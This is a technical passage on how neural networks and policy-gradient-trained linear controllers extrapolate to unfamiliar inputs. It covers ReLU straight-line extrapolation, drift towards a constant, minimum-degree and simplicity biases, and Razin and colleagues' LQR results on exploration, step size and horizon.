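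Straight-line extrapolation can be exactly right if the target is linear, but the network needs more varied data than a linear model. In the plane, a linear model needs only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Xu and colleagues proved that adding $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ is enough for a two-layer network in the kernel regime. The extra points matter because a ReLU network can have different slopes on opposite sides of the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when some coordinates had only one sign in training. A neural controller trained only on rightward drift may therefore respond badly when the robot drifts left, even if the correct response is the mirror image.

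In closed loop, a controller's stability in extreme states can depend on the slope, which the training data barely constrain. In the earlier example, the next state was $x + u$. If the push $u$ is roughly $\beta x$ far out on one axis, each step multiplies the state by about $1 + \beta$, so the state shrinks if $\beta$ is between $-2$ and 0 and grows if $\beta$ is positive or below $-2$.

Smooth activations don't necessarily prevent this growth. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens to zero on one side. They also tested ensembles, which train several networks and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In one test, a model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone,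 but the ensembles were confidently wrong on those same queries. Agreement between several copies of a controller is therefore weak evidence that its action in a distant state is right.

### Drift towards a constant

For images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input:

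$$f^* = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

With squared error, this is the average of the training outputs, and with the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class. The trend appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, were an exception.

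Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions, mostly those found in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input has little signal along these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants added in each layer dominate the output. They measured this shrinkage in image classifiers. They also found that setting the signal at a late layer to zero produced an output close to the optimal constant.

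Their theory covers deep homogeneous ReLU networks and relies on the tendency of gradient flow towards large margins and low-rank weights. It proves that the output is small if an input's internal features have little component along a narrow set of directions. The experiments support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but the theory does not prove it.

This result and straight-line extrapolation can both hold because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit along a ray. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, and their experiments used changes such as noise, rotation and sketches in place of photographs. In a ReLU network with no added constants, doubling the input doubles the output, so an input in a new direction can produce a small output at ordinary size and a large one when scaled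 up. Rocha and colleagues cite a result by Matthias Hein and co-authors that fits this reading: ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. A controller may therefore do little in an unfamiliar state of ordinary size and push very hard in an extreme one.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a similar collapse in tabular foundation models, which are transformers that make predictions for a new table after reading labelled rows from it. When inputs are so far from those rows that the model's attention no longer distinguishes between the rows, the model makes the same prediction for all of these inputs. Its accuracy on them is then only that of a constant guess.

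Whether the constant is a safe action depends on the training objective. Kang and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for naming an image's class correctly, $-4$ for naming it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns $(1 - 9 \times 4)/10 = -3.5$ on average. On unfamiliar images, the predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards drifted towards $-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier's predictions drifted towards the class frequencies, and it almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

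For a controller that copies continuous actions under squared error, the constant would be the teacher's average action. If the teacher steered left around obstacles as often as right, the average is straight ahead, which is dangerous when an unfamiliar obstacle is in the way. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left imitation learning and policy gradient in longer tasks to future work.

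### Low-degree rules for unseen combinations

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies this with Boolean functions, whose variables are each 1 or $-1$. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. The learner sees every input in one part of the domain and none in the rest.

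Suppose a cart has two switches that each reverse its steering, so flipping both restores normal steering. Let $x_i$ be $-1$ if switch $i$ is flipped and $1$ otherwise. The controller should then multiply its steering command by $x_1 x_2$. Training never includes a run with both switches flipped.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In training? | Correct multiplier $x_1 x_2$ | Degree-one rule $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
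| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −3 |

Both rules fit the training data exactly. In the unseen case, where both switches are flipped, the degree-one rule steers three times as hard as it should, in the wrong direction. Every function of the two switches that fits the data has the form $(1 - \alpha)(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \alpha x_1 x_2$. Its value in the unseen case is $-3 + 4\alpha$, which is correct only when $\alpha = 1$.

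Abbe and colleagues found that several models learn a function close to the one with $\alpha = 0$, which they call the minimum-degree interpolator. Among the functions that fit the data, it puts the least weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on.

The random features model, one of those Abbe and colleagues studied, favors low-degree functions because of the least-norm bias of linear regression. It is a two-layer network that keeps its random first layer and trains only the second, so the bias applies to the second-layer weights. Products of many inputs appear only weakly in random features, so with $d$ inputs, a product of $k$ of them needs weights with a squared norm of order $d^k$. With 15 inputs, that is roughly 15 for a single input and 225 for a product of two, ignoring constants. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for suitable activations and functions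 that depend on only a few inputs, this model converges to the minimum-degree interpolator as the numbers of features and inputs grow.

They also proved versions for two kinds of linear network when one input is fixed in training. Their evidence for transformers was experimental. On three tasks with 15 inputs, the transformers learned almost exactly the minimum-degree rule, while ordinary multilayer networks kept some of the higher-degree term. The bias weakened in some cases, such as when the function used nearly all the inputs.

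Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, later showed that the result can fail when inputs take more than two values. In their example, the correct output is always 1, and the first input is always 1 in training. The minimum-degree solution is the constant 1, but a random features model learns $\frac{2}{5}x_1 + \frac{3}{5}$, which gives 0.2 when $x_1$ is $-1$. Transformers sometimes learned the minimum-degree rule and sometimes a higher-degree one. Most sensor readings take many values, so the prediction is more plausible for a controller's switches and modes than for positions and speeds.

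Experiments on truly Boolean inputs confirm the bias and show a way to remove it. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the two-switch problem. A standard transformer scored 100% on seen inputs and 0% on unseen ones. Adding an attention mask that favoured interaction between the two relevant inputs raised the unseen score to 100%, but this requires already knowing which inputs interact. Setting the initial weights to produce the same attention pattern left the unseen score at 0%, and they found that training tends to erase such patterns.

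Part of this bias may exist before training. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers favour functions with low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when one input is flipped. Theory for trained transformers is less complete. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proves that transformers generalise well on low-degree functions, but only for an idealised learner that finds flat minima.

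### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

A preference for low degree is one form of simplicity bias. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), Shah and co-authors showed in 2020 that networks may rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict better. One cause is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In that paper's main demonstration, the researchers trained a network on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, then tested it on unaltered pictures. Brightness alone separated the training pictures, so the network could classify them without learning what the animals look like.

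Suppose a robot must turn left or right at each junction. An arrow on the wall gives a strong signal, $x_1 = 3$ for right and $-3$ for left. The shape of the passage gives a weaker signal, $x_2 = 1$ for right and $-1$ for left. The two signals always agree in training. The robot uses a linear classifier, trained from zero weights with the logistic loss, and turns right when $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is positive.

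Each training example changes the weights in proportion to $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is its margin, the score multiplied by the correct label. All the examples lie along $(3, 1)$, so the weights grow in that direction. When they reach $(1.5, 0.5)$, the margin is 5 and the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so learning has almost stopped. Without the arrow, the weight on passage shape would have to reach 5 to achieve the same margin. With the arrow it is only 0.5, although the data contain just as much information about shape in both cases.

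This helps if the arrows are reliable and shadows sometimes corrupt the robot's view of the passage. At a right turn where the shape signal is wrong, the input is $(3, -1)$, the score is 4, and the robot correctly turns right. But if someone has hung the arrow at a right turn backwards, the input is $(-3, 1)$, the score is $-4$, and the robot turns left. Here the arrow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the new setting. A similar ambiguity can arise over which goal an agent learns to pursue.

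*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for neural networks in the kernel regime with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. When two features are coupled, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds shortcut learning with squared error too, so the bias towards large margins can't be its only cause.

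The strongest theoretical confirmation so far is *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), which analyses a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, without the kernel approximation. The correct label depends on the product of two inputs, as in the cart example, while a third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Large margins on the examples that fit the shortcut then slow further learning. If the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the correct rule had there been no shortcut.

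Counterexamples can reverse the effect. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has fitted the shortcut, examples that agree with the shortcut contribute little gradient, so the few that contradict it gain influence. In the robot example, suppose one junction in a hundred has a backwards arrow. At weights of $(1.5, 0.5)$, the 99 normal junctions have a combined factor of about 0.66, and the misleading one has a factor of 0.98. The maximum-margin direction for this data is $(0, 1)$, so a linear classifier would eventually ignore the arrow, though perhaps very slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that their ReLU network, with a constant share of counterexamples, eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut.

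The rule a network learns also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total is the length of the rule plus the bits needed to describe each example using it, which increase with the rule's inaccuracy. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs an extra 0.1 bits per example, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits per example. The network would then choose the shortcut until there were 9,000 examples.

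More data can also make a network behave worse on unfamiliar inputs. Simplicity bias protects against complicated cues that work only in the training environments, but with enough examples, these cues become worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits, with colour as a simple shortcut and watermarks as a complicated cue, and the networks changed which features they relied on much as the theory predicted. A controller trained for a very long time in a few buildings might likewise come to rely on details peculiar to those buildings.

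A simple feature can be weaker than others. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared optimisers on images of digits with an extra pixel that revealed the label. The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent helped when the pixel was faint and hurt when it was bright.

### Changing the bias through the activation function

If the architecture causes part of the simplicity bias, changing the architecture should change the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by learning new activation functions to replace the ReLU. They defined each activation by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve performance on validation data. They measured the trained network's complexity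 by how much its output varied along straight paths between training examples.

The benefit depended on the task. Learned activations gave almost no benefit on image classification, where a search that started from a ReLU ended close to the GELU that many networks already use. But when networks had to predict the same class labels as numbers, learned activations clearly improved accuracy and produced more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data, where standard networks often do worse than decision trees, learned activations closed the gap. They also helped on arithmetic tasks where ReLU networks generalise only long after fitting their training data. On one modular addition task, the network with learned activations converged about ten times faster.

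The shortcut experiment used collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A learned activation could make the network rely on either part, but this required validation images in which only the wanted part predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature was right. With long enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler feature. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent, but this return to the digit suggests that the course of training still matters.

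None of these tasks involved control, but a controller that outputs a continuous force is also solving a regression problem. Some good controllers need to change their output abruptly, like a thermostat that switches on at a threshold. A standard network may smooth out such a switch, especially when the training data has few states near the threshold.

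## When does a linear controller handle starting states it never saw?

Under policy gradient, a controller's own actions help determine which states it learns from. Razin and colleagues studied how well a linear controller trained this way handles starting states in directions its training starts did not cover. They found that this depends largely on which states the system visited during training.

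### A control problem with many solutions

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control theory, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The state $x_h$ is a list of $D$ numbers that changes according to

$$x_{h+1} = A x_h + B u_h$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves on its own, and $B$ describes how the action $u_h$ changes that motion. The cost of a run is the sum of $x_h^\top Q x_h + u_h^\top R u_h$ over its steps. $Q$ sets the penalty for states away from zero, and $R$ sets the penalty for large actions.

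*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) shows why earlier theory usually requires training starts that span the state space. Wherever the gradient is zero, either the controller is optimal or the states it visits fail to span the state space. If the training starts span the space, so do the visited states, and every point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global optimum. More recent work on variants of the problem, such as *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025), still makes this kind of assumption.

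Razin and colleagues instead train from starting states that leave at least one direction uncovered. They set $R = 0$, so the objective does not penalize actions. The action has as many independent components as the state, so $B$ is an invertible square matrix and the controller can produce any next state. The controller is $u_h = Kx_h$, and $K$ starts at zero. In most of their results, $Q$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

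If $S$ is the set of training starts, the training cost is then

$$J(K) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x_0 \in S} \sum_{h=0}^{H} \left\| (A + BK)^h x_0 \right\|^2$$

The term for $h = 0$ is the same for every controller, and the other terms can't be negative. The best a controller can do is to make them all zero, which happens exactly when

$$(A + BK)\,x_0 = 0 \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in S$$

So an optimal controller sends every training start to zero in one step. This condition fixes $K$ on the training starts and their linear combinations. $K$ is free in the directions perpendicular to the training starts, like the entries $a$ and $b$ in the earlier example.

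Let $U$ be a set of perpendicular unit vectors that covers those free directions. Razin and colleagues score a controller on $U$ in two ways. The optimality measure is the average squared length of the state after one step:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}(K) = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{v \in U} \left\| (A + BK)\,v \right\|^2$$

The cost measure is the average cost of whole runs from $U$, minus the lowest possible cost. It can be very different from the optimality measure. In the earlier example with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the distance from the origin doubles at each step, so the optimality measure is 4, but the cost measure over ten steps is about 1.4 million. A controller that makes either measure zero also makes the other zero.

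The baseline controller, $K_{\text{no-ext}}$, gives the correct control input at every training start and zero input in directions perpendicular to those starts. The error ratio is a trained controller's error divided by the baseline's. A ratio of 1 means training produced no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

### Why exploration is necessary

Consider a single visited state $x$ and the squared length of the state that follows it, $\|(A + BK)x\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to $K$ is

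$$2B^\top (A + BK)\,x\,x^\top$$

This is a column of numbers multiplied by the row $x^\top$, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of $x$. The full gradient also has to account for the effect of each action on all the later costs:

$$\nabla J(K) = 2B^\top \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \left( \sum_{s=1}^{H-h} \left[(A+BK)^{s-1}\right]^\top (A+BK)^s \right) \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x_0 \in S} x_h x_h^\top$$

The bracket contains those later effects. It multiplies $x_h x_h^\top$ from the left, so every row of the product is a multiple of $x_h^\top$. Every row of the gradient is therefore a linear combination of visited states. Since $K$ starts at zero and changes only by multiples of these gradients, its rows are also combinations of visited states throughout training. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every visited state, then $Kv = 0$ and the controller outputs zero for any state along $v$.

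The argument for linear regression also applies here, with visited states in place of training inputs. Razin and colleagues use "exploration" to mean the extent to which visited states point in directions that the starting states used in training do not cover. In reinforcement learning, the word usually refers to an agent deliberately trying out actions. Here the system drifts into new states without any added random actions, because the controller is not yet good enough to stop it.

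If the visited states stay in the span of the training starts, the optimality measure stays exactly at the baseline's value, however long training lasts. The proof of this part does not require an invertible $B$ or a particular $Q$.

Suppose a controller regulates the temperature of two rooms that exchange no heat, each with its own heater. In every training run, only the first room starts too cold. The second room stays at its target throughout, so the controller never learns to heat it. If some heat leaks through the wall between the rooms, a cold first room also cools the second, so training runs include states in which the second room needs heat.

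### Two systems in the plane

The smallest case has $D = 2$ and $B = I$, the identity matrix. Training uses the single starting state $e_1 = (1, 0)$, and the unseen direction is $e_2 = (0, 1)$.

If $A = I$ as well, this is the earlier example, in which the state moves only when the controller pushes it. The run starts on the first axis and never leaves it, because the gradient changes only the push along that axis. With a horizon of 2 and a step size of $1/6$, one gradient step sets the top-left entry of $K$ to $-1$ and leaves the others at zero. The controller now sends $e_1$ to zero, which ends training. At $e_2$ it applies no push, so the error ratio is 1. The ratio would be the same with a longer horizon or a different step size. Razin and colleagues proved the same result for identity systems of any size and any set of training starts that leaves a direction uncovered. The optimality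 measure stays at 1 and the cost measure stays at $H$, because a state in an uncovered direction never moves.

Now suppose that $A$ swaps the axes, so that $e_1$ becomes $e_2$ after one step and $e_2$ becomes $e_1$. A weight on a spring is a little like this, since its displacement turns into speed and back again. During training, the matrix that produces the next state has the form

$$A + K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & q \\ p & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

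Here $p$ is how much of $e_1$ survives as $e_2$ after one step, and $q$ is how much of $e_2$ survives as $e_1$. Both are 1 before training. The two zeros stay at zero because the gradient on them is zero. With a horizon of 2, the run from $e_1$ goes to $p\,e_2$ and then to $pq\,e_1$, so

$$J = 1 + p^2 + p^2q^2$$

The minimum is 1, which requires $p = 0$ but allows any $q$. At the start of training, the derivative with respect to $p$ is $2p(1 + q^2) = 4$ and the derivative with respect to $q$ is $2p^2q = 2$. A gradient step of size $1/4$ therefore lowers $p$ from 1 to 0 and $q$ from 1 to 0.5. This step finishes training, and the controller now sends $e_2$ to half of $e_1$. The squared length of that state is 0.25, compared with 1 under the baseline, so the error ratio is 0.25.

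With a horizon of 8, the run passes through each axis four times before its final state. The two derivatives are then much closer, at 40 and 32. A step of $1/40$ sets $p$ to zero and lowers $q$ to 0.2, which gives an error ratio of 0.04.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version for a "shift" system, which moves $e_1$ to $e_2$, $e_2$ to $e_3$ and so on, and finally $e_D$ back to $e_1$. They assume that the horizon is a multiple of $D$ and that the step size is $1/(H^2/D + H)$. Policy gradient again finishes in one step, at a controller $K_{\text{pg}}$ with

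$$\frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}(K_{\text{pg}})}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}(K_{\text{no-ext}})} \le \frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

The same bound holds for the cost measure. It approaches zero as the horizon grows, so extrapolation becomes perfect in the limit. The bound is exact in two dimensions, where it reproduces 0.25 and 0.04, but loose in higher dimensions. After one step, the controller shrinks $e_d$ to a fraction $2(d-1)/(H+D)$ of its length. With $D = H = 5$, these fractions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four unseen axes, and the actual error ratio is 0.30, compared with a bound of 0.64. The controller does worst on the axes that the run reaches last, because a bad action there has fewer remaining steps in which to add to the cost.

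### The effect of the step size

These ratios depend on the step size, unlike the final solution in linear regression. In the swap example, $q$ has a gradient only while $p$ is above zero, because the run reaches $e_2$ only if the controller fails to stop it at $e_1$. One large step changes both $p$ and $q$ while $p$ is still 1. With many small steps, $p$ shrinks gradually, so the state's component along $e_2$ also shrinks and $q$ stops improving.

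The limit of infinitely small steps is easy to calculate for a horizon of 2. Dividing one derivative by the other and integrating shows that $p^2 = q^2 + 2\ln q$ throughout training. Training ends when $p = 0$, which gives $q^2 \approx 0.57$. The table compares this limit with the single large step.

| System | Horizon | Step size | State after one step from $e_2$ | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
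| Identity | 2 | 1/6 | $e_2$ | 1 |
| Swap | 2 | 1/4 | $0.5\,e_1$ | 0.25 |
| Swap | 2 | Infinitely small | $0.75\,e_1$ | 0.57 |
| Swap | 8 | 1/40 | $0.2\,e_1$ | 0.04 |
| Swap | 8 | Infinitely small | $0.66\,e_1$ | 0.43 |

A longer horizon helps much less when the gradient steps are tiny. As the horizon grows without limit, the ratio in this example levels off at about 0.40. The guarantee of perfect extrapolation depends on one particular step size, large enough to finish training in a single step. Exploration has an effect at any step size, but a controller that improves gradually also explores less and less as it improves.

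Extrapolation also depends on the cost function. If only the first coordinate of the state is penalized, the swap example with a horizon of 2 has $J = 1 + p^2q^2$, which is symmetric in $p$ and $q$. Both derivatives are 2, so a step of $1/2$ sends $p$ and $q$ to zero together. Razin and colleagues proved that for shift systems of any size, a cost on the first coordinate alone gives perfect extrapolation even with a finite horizon. They attribute this to the run incurring a cost only once per cycle, which makes the gradient weight every action in the cycle equally.

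### Not the controller of least norm

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. In this control problem, the smallest-norm optimal controller is the baseline $K_{\text{no-ext}}$. Any other optimal controller equals the baseline plus a nonzero term that acts only on the perpendicular directions, which increases the norm. If policy gradient minimised the norm, it would find the baseline and never extrapolate.

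In the swap example, the baseline has a single nonzero entry, $-1$, and a squared norm of 1. The controller that policy gradient reaches in one step has a second entry of $-0.5$ with a horizon of 2, or $-0.8$ with a horizon of 8. Its squared norm is 1.25 or 1.64. For shift systems in general, Razin and colleagues show that the squared norm of $K_{\text{pg}}$ exceeds the minimum by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D-1} \left( 1 - \frac{2j}{H+D} \right)^2$$

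which grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The regression result does not apply to control because the training inputs are no longer fixed. In regression, the weights stay in the span of the training inputs, and only one solution in that span fits the data. In control, the rows of $K$ stay in the span of the visited states. When that span is larger than the span of the training starts, it contains many optimal controllers. In the swap example, the visited states span the whole plane, so this constraint excludes no value of $q$. The course of training determines $q$, so the step size and the horizon affect it.

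Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity. Any such measure would have to account for the dependence on the step size, so a simple penalty on $K$ is unlikely to work.

In the swap example, weight decay would remove almost all of the controller's extrapolation while hardly changing the training cost. After training, nothing in that cost keeps $q$ at 0.5. A small penalty on the squared size of $K$ would slowly pull $q$ back to nearly 1, since the controller applies no push at $e_2$ when $q = 1$.

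### Systems chosen at random

The identity system allows no exploration, while the shift system visits every axis in turn. Most systems lie somewhere in between, and there a visit to a new direction does not guarantee a better response to it. Take $B = I$, a horizon of 2, the start $e_1$, and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The untrained run goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ and then to $(0.75, 0.5)$. The middle state lies partly along $e_2$, so the gradient step adds a push at $e_2$ that opposes the last state, in the direction $(-0.75, -0.5)$. Without control, $e_2$ already moves in roughly that direction, to $(-0.5, 0)$, so the push takes it further from the origin. If training continues with a step size of 0.05 until the cost reaches its minimum, the error ratio is about 1.2, which means the controller does worse on $e_2$ than if it had learned nothing there.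 Training reduced the response to the mixed state $(1, 0.5)$ without reducing the response to $e_2$.

Razin and colleagues studied what happens on average when every entry of $A$ is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$. This scaling keeps the typical strength of $A$ about the same in any dimension. From any nonzero start $x_0$, such a system explores the whole space with probability one, meaning that the states $x_0, Ax_0, \dots, A^{D-1}x_0$ span it. These states fail to span the space only if a certain polynomial in the entries of $A$ is zero. The polynomial is nonzero for at least one $A$, so for a random $A$ it is zero with probability zero.

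Their theorem concerns $K^{(2)}$, the controller after a single gradient step from zero. For a horizon above 1 and a small enough step size $\eta$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}(K^{(2)})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}(K_{\text{no-ext}})\right]} \le 1 - \eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{D}$$

where the averages are over random choices of $A$. The result holds for one training start of length 1, or for several perpendicular ones. The factor $H(H-1)$ is zero when $H = 1$, as it should be, because a run of one step gives the controller no chance to act anywhere except at the training start.

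The proof compares the gradient of the training cost with the gradient of the error on unseen directions. If the two gradients are broadly aligned, a small step that lowers the training cost also lowers the error. The inner product of the gradients is a sum of terms that each contain the overlap between an unseen direction and a state visited in training. Razin and colleagues show that the average of this inner product is at least $2H(H-1)/D$. They then rule out a gradient so large that the step overshoots. This requires averaging long products of random matrices, which they do with a method from topology that counts the ways to glue the edges of polygons together into surfaces.

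"Small enough" is a severe condition. The theorem requires

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{4DH(H-1)\,(4H-1)!!}$$

where $(4H-1)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $4H-1$. With $D = 5$ and $H = 2$, that product is 105, the largest permitted step is $1/4200$, and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.01%. With $H = 5$, the product is about 650 million, and the guaranteed improvement is of the order of one part in 100 billion.

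A second version of the theorem holds with high probability for individual systems, not just on average, but only in very high dimensions. With one training start and a horizon of 2, the state would need more than 12,000 dimensions for the theorem to guarantee an improvement with 90% probability.

The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size. It covers only the first gradient step, only the optimality measure and only Gaussian systems. Because the early gradients change the system's later behaviour, a good first step does not imply a good final controller. Razin and colleagues list these limits and rely on experiments for the cases the theorem does not cover.

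### What happened in experiments

The main experiments used states of five numbers, a horizon of 5, and three kinds of system: identity, shift and random. $B$ and $Q$ were identity matrices. Training used the first one or more axes as starting states, and testing used the rest. Policy gradient took 100,000 steps of size 0.001, and the median training cost ended within $10^{-8}$ of its minimum, so nearly all remaining differences between controllers concern states that the training cost doesn't constrain. Razin and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds and reported the median and the middle half of the results.

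Controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate at all. Controllers for the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially, but not perfectly, by both measures. For the random systems, this result is far stronger evidence than the theorem, because training ran to the end with a step size more than 200 million times the largest the theorem permits.

For the shift system, the step size of 0.001 is a hundred times smaller than the $1/10$ assumed in the exact result, so the limit of infinitely small steps is probably the better guide. With one training start, that limit gives an error ratio of about 0.63, compared with 0.30 for the single large step.

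Random systems often, but not always, led to weaker extrapolation than the shift system, and the theory doesn't explain the difference. The example above, in which exploration made matters worse, suggests a possible reason. In a shift system, the state visits each unseen axis separately, so the gradient reduces the response to that axis alone. When the state instead visits mixtures of directions, as in a random system, improving the response to a mixture can worsen the response to one of its parts.

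Further experiments varied the setting:

- With a horizon of 8 instead of 5, extrapolation improved. But training became unstable, and Razin and colleagues could not reliably train controllers in five dimensions with horizons much longer than 8.
- With 40 dimensions and a horizon of 40, the pattern across the three systems was similar. These experiments used ten seeds, smaller steps and twice as many of them, and training ended less close to the minimum.
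- When $B$ and $Q$ were random as well as $A$, extrapolation was significantly better than when only $A$ was random. Razin and colleagues leave this unexplained too.

The instability limits how far a designer can lengthen the horizon to get more exploration. The cost over a long horizon contains high powers of $A + BK$, so a small change to the controller can greatly change the cost and its gradient.

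All of these systems are linear and noise-free, and the gradients are exact. Razin and colleagues also tested neural controllers on a simulated pendulum and a quadcopter, where the theory applies only by analogy.

### How restrictive are free actions?

The assumption that $R = 0$ has practical uses, even though real actuators use energy and wear out. With no penalty on actions, the problem becomes deadbeat control, which aims to bring the state to zero in as few steps as possible. Razin and colleagues cite applications in uninterruptible power supplies and in a walking machine. However, a deadbeat controller may need very large actions, especially when the time steps are short, and it depends on an accurate model of the system.

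The problem is underdetermined because the training starts are limited and actions are unpenalised, so the controller can finish each run at once and never visit other directions. Unpenalised actions alone would not cause this. Kučera's *Deadbeat Response is l2 Optimal* proves that, for a broad class of systems, a deadbeat controller is the unique solution of an LQR problem with a suitable state cost and no penalty on actions. In one of its examples, with three state variables and two actions, a family of controllers brings every state to zero in two steps, but only one of them minimises the cost. The solution is unique because Kučera requires the controller to be optimal from every starting state. Similarly, when $B$ is invertible, training starts that span the state space leave only $K = -B^{-1}A$.

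Penalising actions can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the swap system has an infinite horizon and $R = I$, so that actions and states are penalised equally. The best controller then cancels only about 62% of the motion at each step, because cancelling more would increase the action penalty by more than it reduced the state penalty. From $e_1$, the state goes to $0.38\,e_2$, then to $0.15\,e_1$, and so on. An optimal run visits both axes, so the controller must act correctly on both, and Razin and colleagues prove that the training objective has a single minimiser. Any algorithm that reaches the minimum will therefore extrapolate perfectly, whatever its implicit bias.

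With the same penalty on actions, the identity system still requires exploration. The state shrinks towards zero along the first axis and never leaves that axis, so infinitely many controllers remain optimal. The gradient of the action penalty at a visited state $x$ again has rows that are multiples of $x$, so the row argument still holds, and a controller that starts at zero will still do nothing at $e_2$.

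The theory is incomplete when the objective penalizes actions and the horizon is finite. Razin and colleagues ran policy gradient on a finite-horizon version of the shift problem from many random initial controllers, and the final controllers differed from one another by at most 0.000027. For practical purposes, that problem probably also has one solution.

The penalty on actions, $R$, can also be small. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) describes a controller for tiny mechanical devices that lets the user set $R$ freely, with larger values making the controller more conservative and smaller ones more aggressive. Suppose $R = 0.01\,I$ in the swap system. The best controller then sends $e_1$ to about $0.01\,e_2$, so a mistake at $e_2$ has a weight of only about 0.0001 in the training cost. The solution is unique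 in principle, but the gradient that would correct the push at $e_2$ is so weak that training may well stop long before the push is corrected. The resulting controller would then still depend mostly on what happened early in training, much as it does when actions carry no penalty.

Noise is another source of exploration. *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) shows that if the starting states and the random disturbances both cover every direction, the visited states do too, under any controller. Disturbances alone would be enough from the second step of a run onwards, so a single training start could determine the whole controller. But the paper notes that in many applications, such as inventory models, the visited states may not cover every direction.

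The assumption about $B$ is arguably more restrictive than the one about $R$. It requires as many independent actions as state variables, but a pendulum has two state variables, angle and speed, and only one motor. Even the best controller usually can't bring such a system to its target in one step, so the system passes through other states on the way. Training on it may therefore determine more of the controller's behaviour than in the cases Razin and colleagues analysed, although their guarantees of successful extrapolation don't cover such systems.

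## Does the result carry over to neural network controllers?

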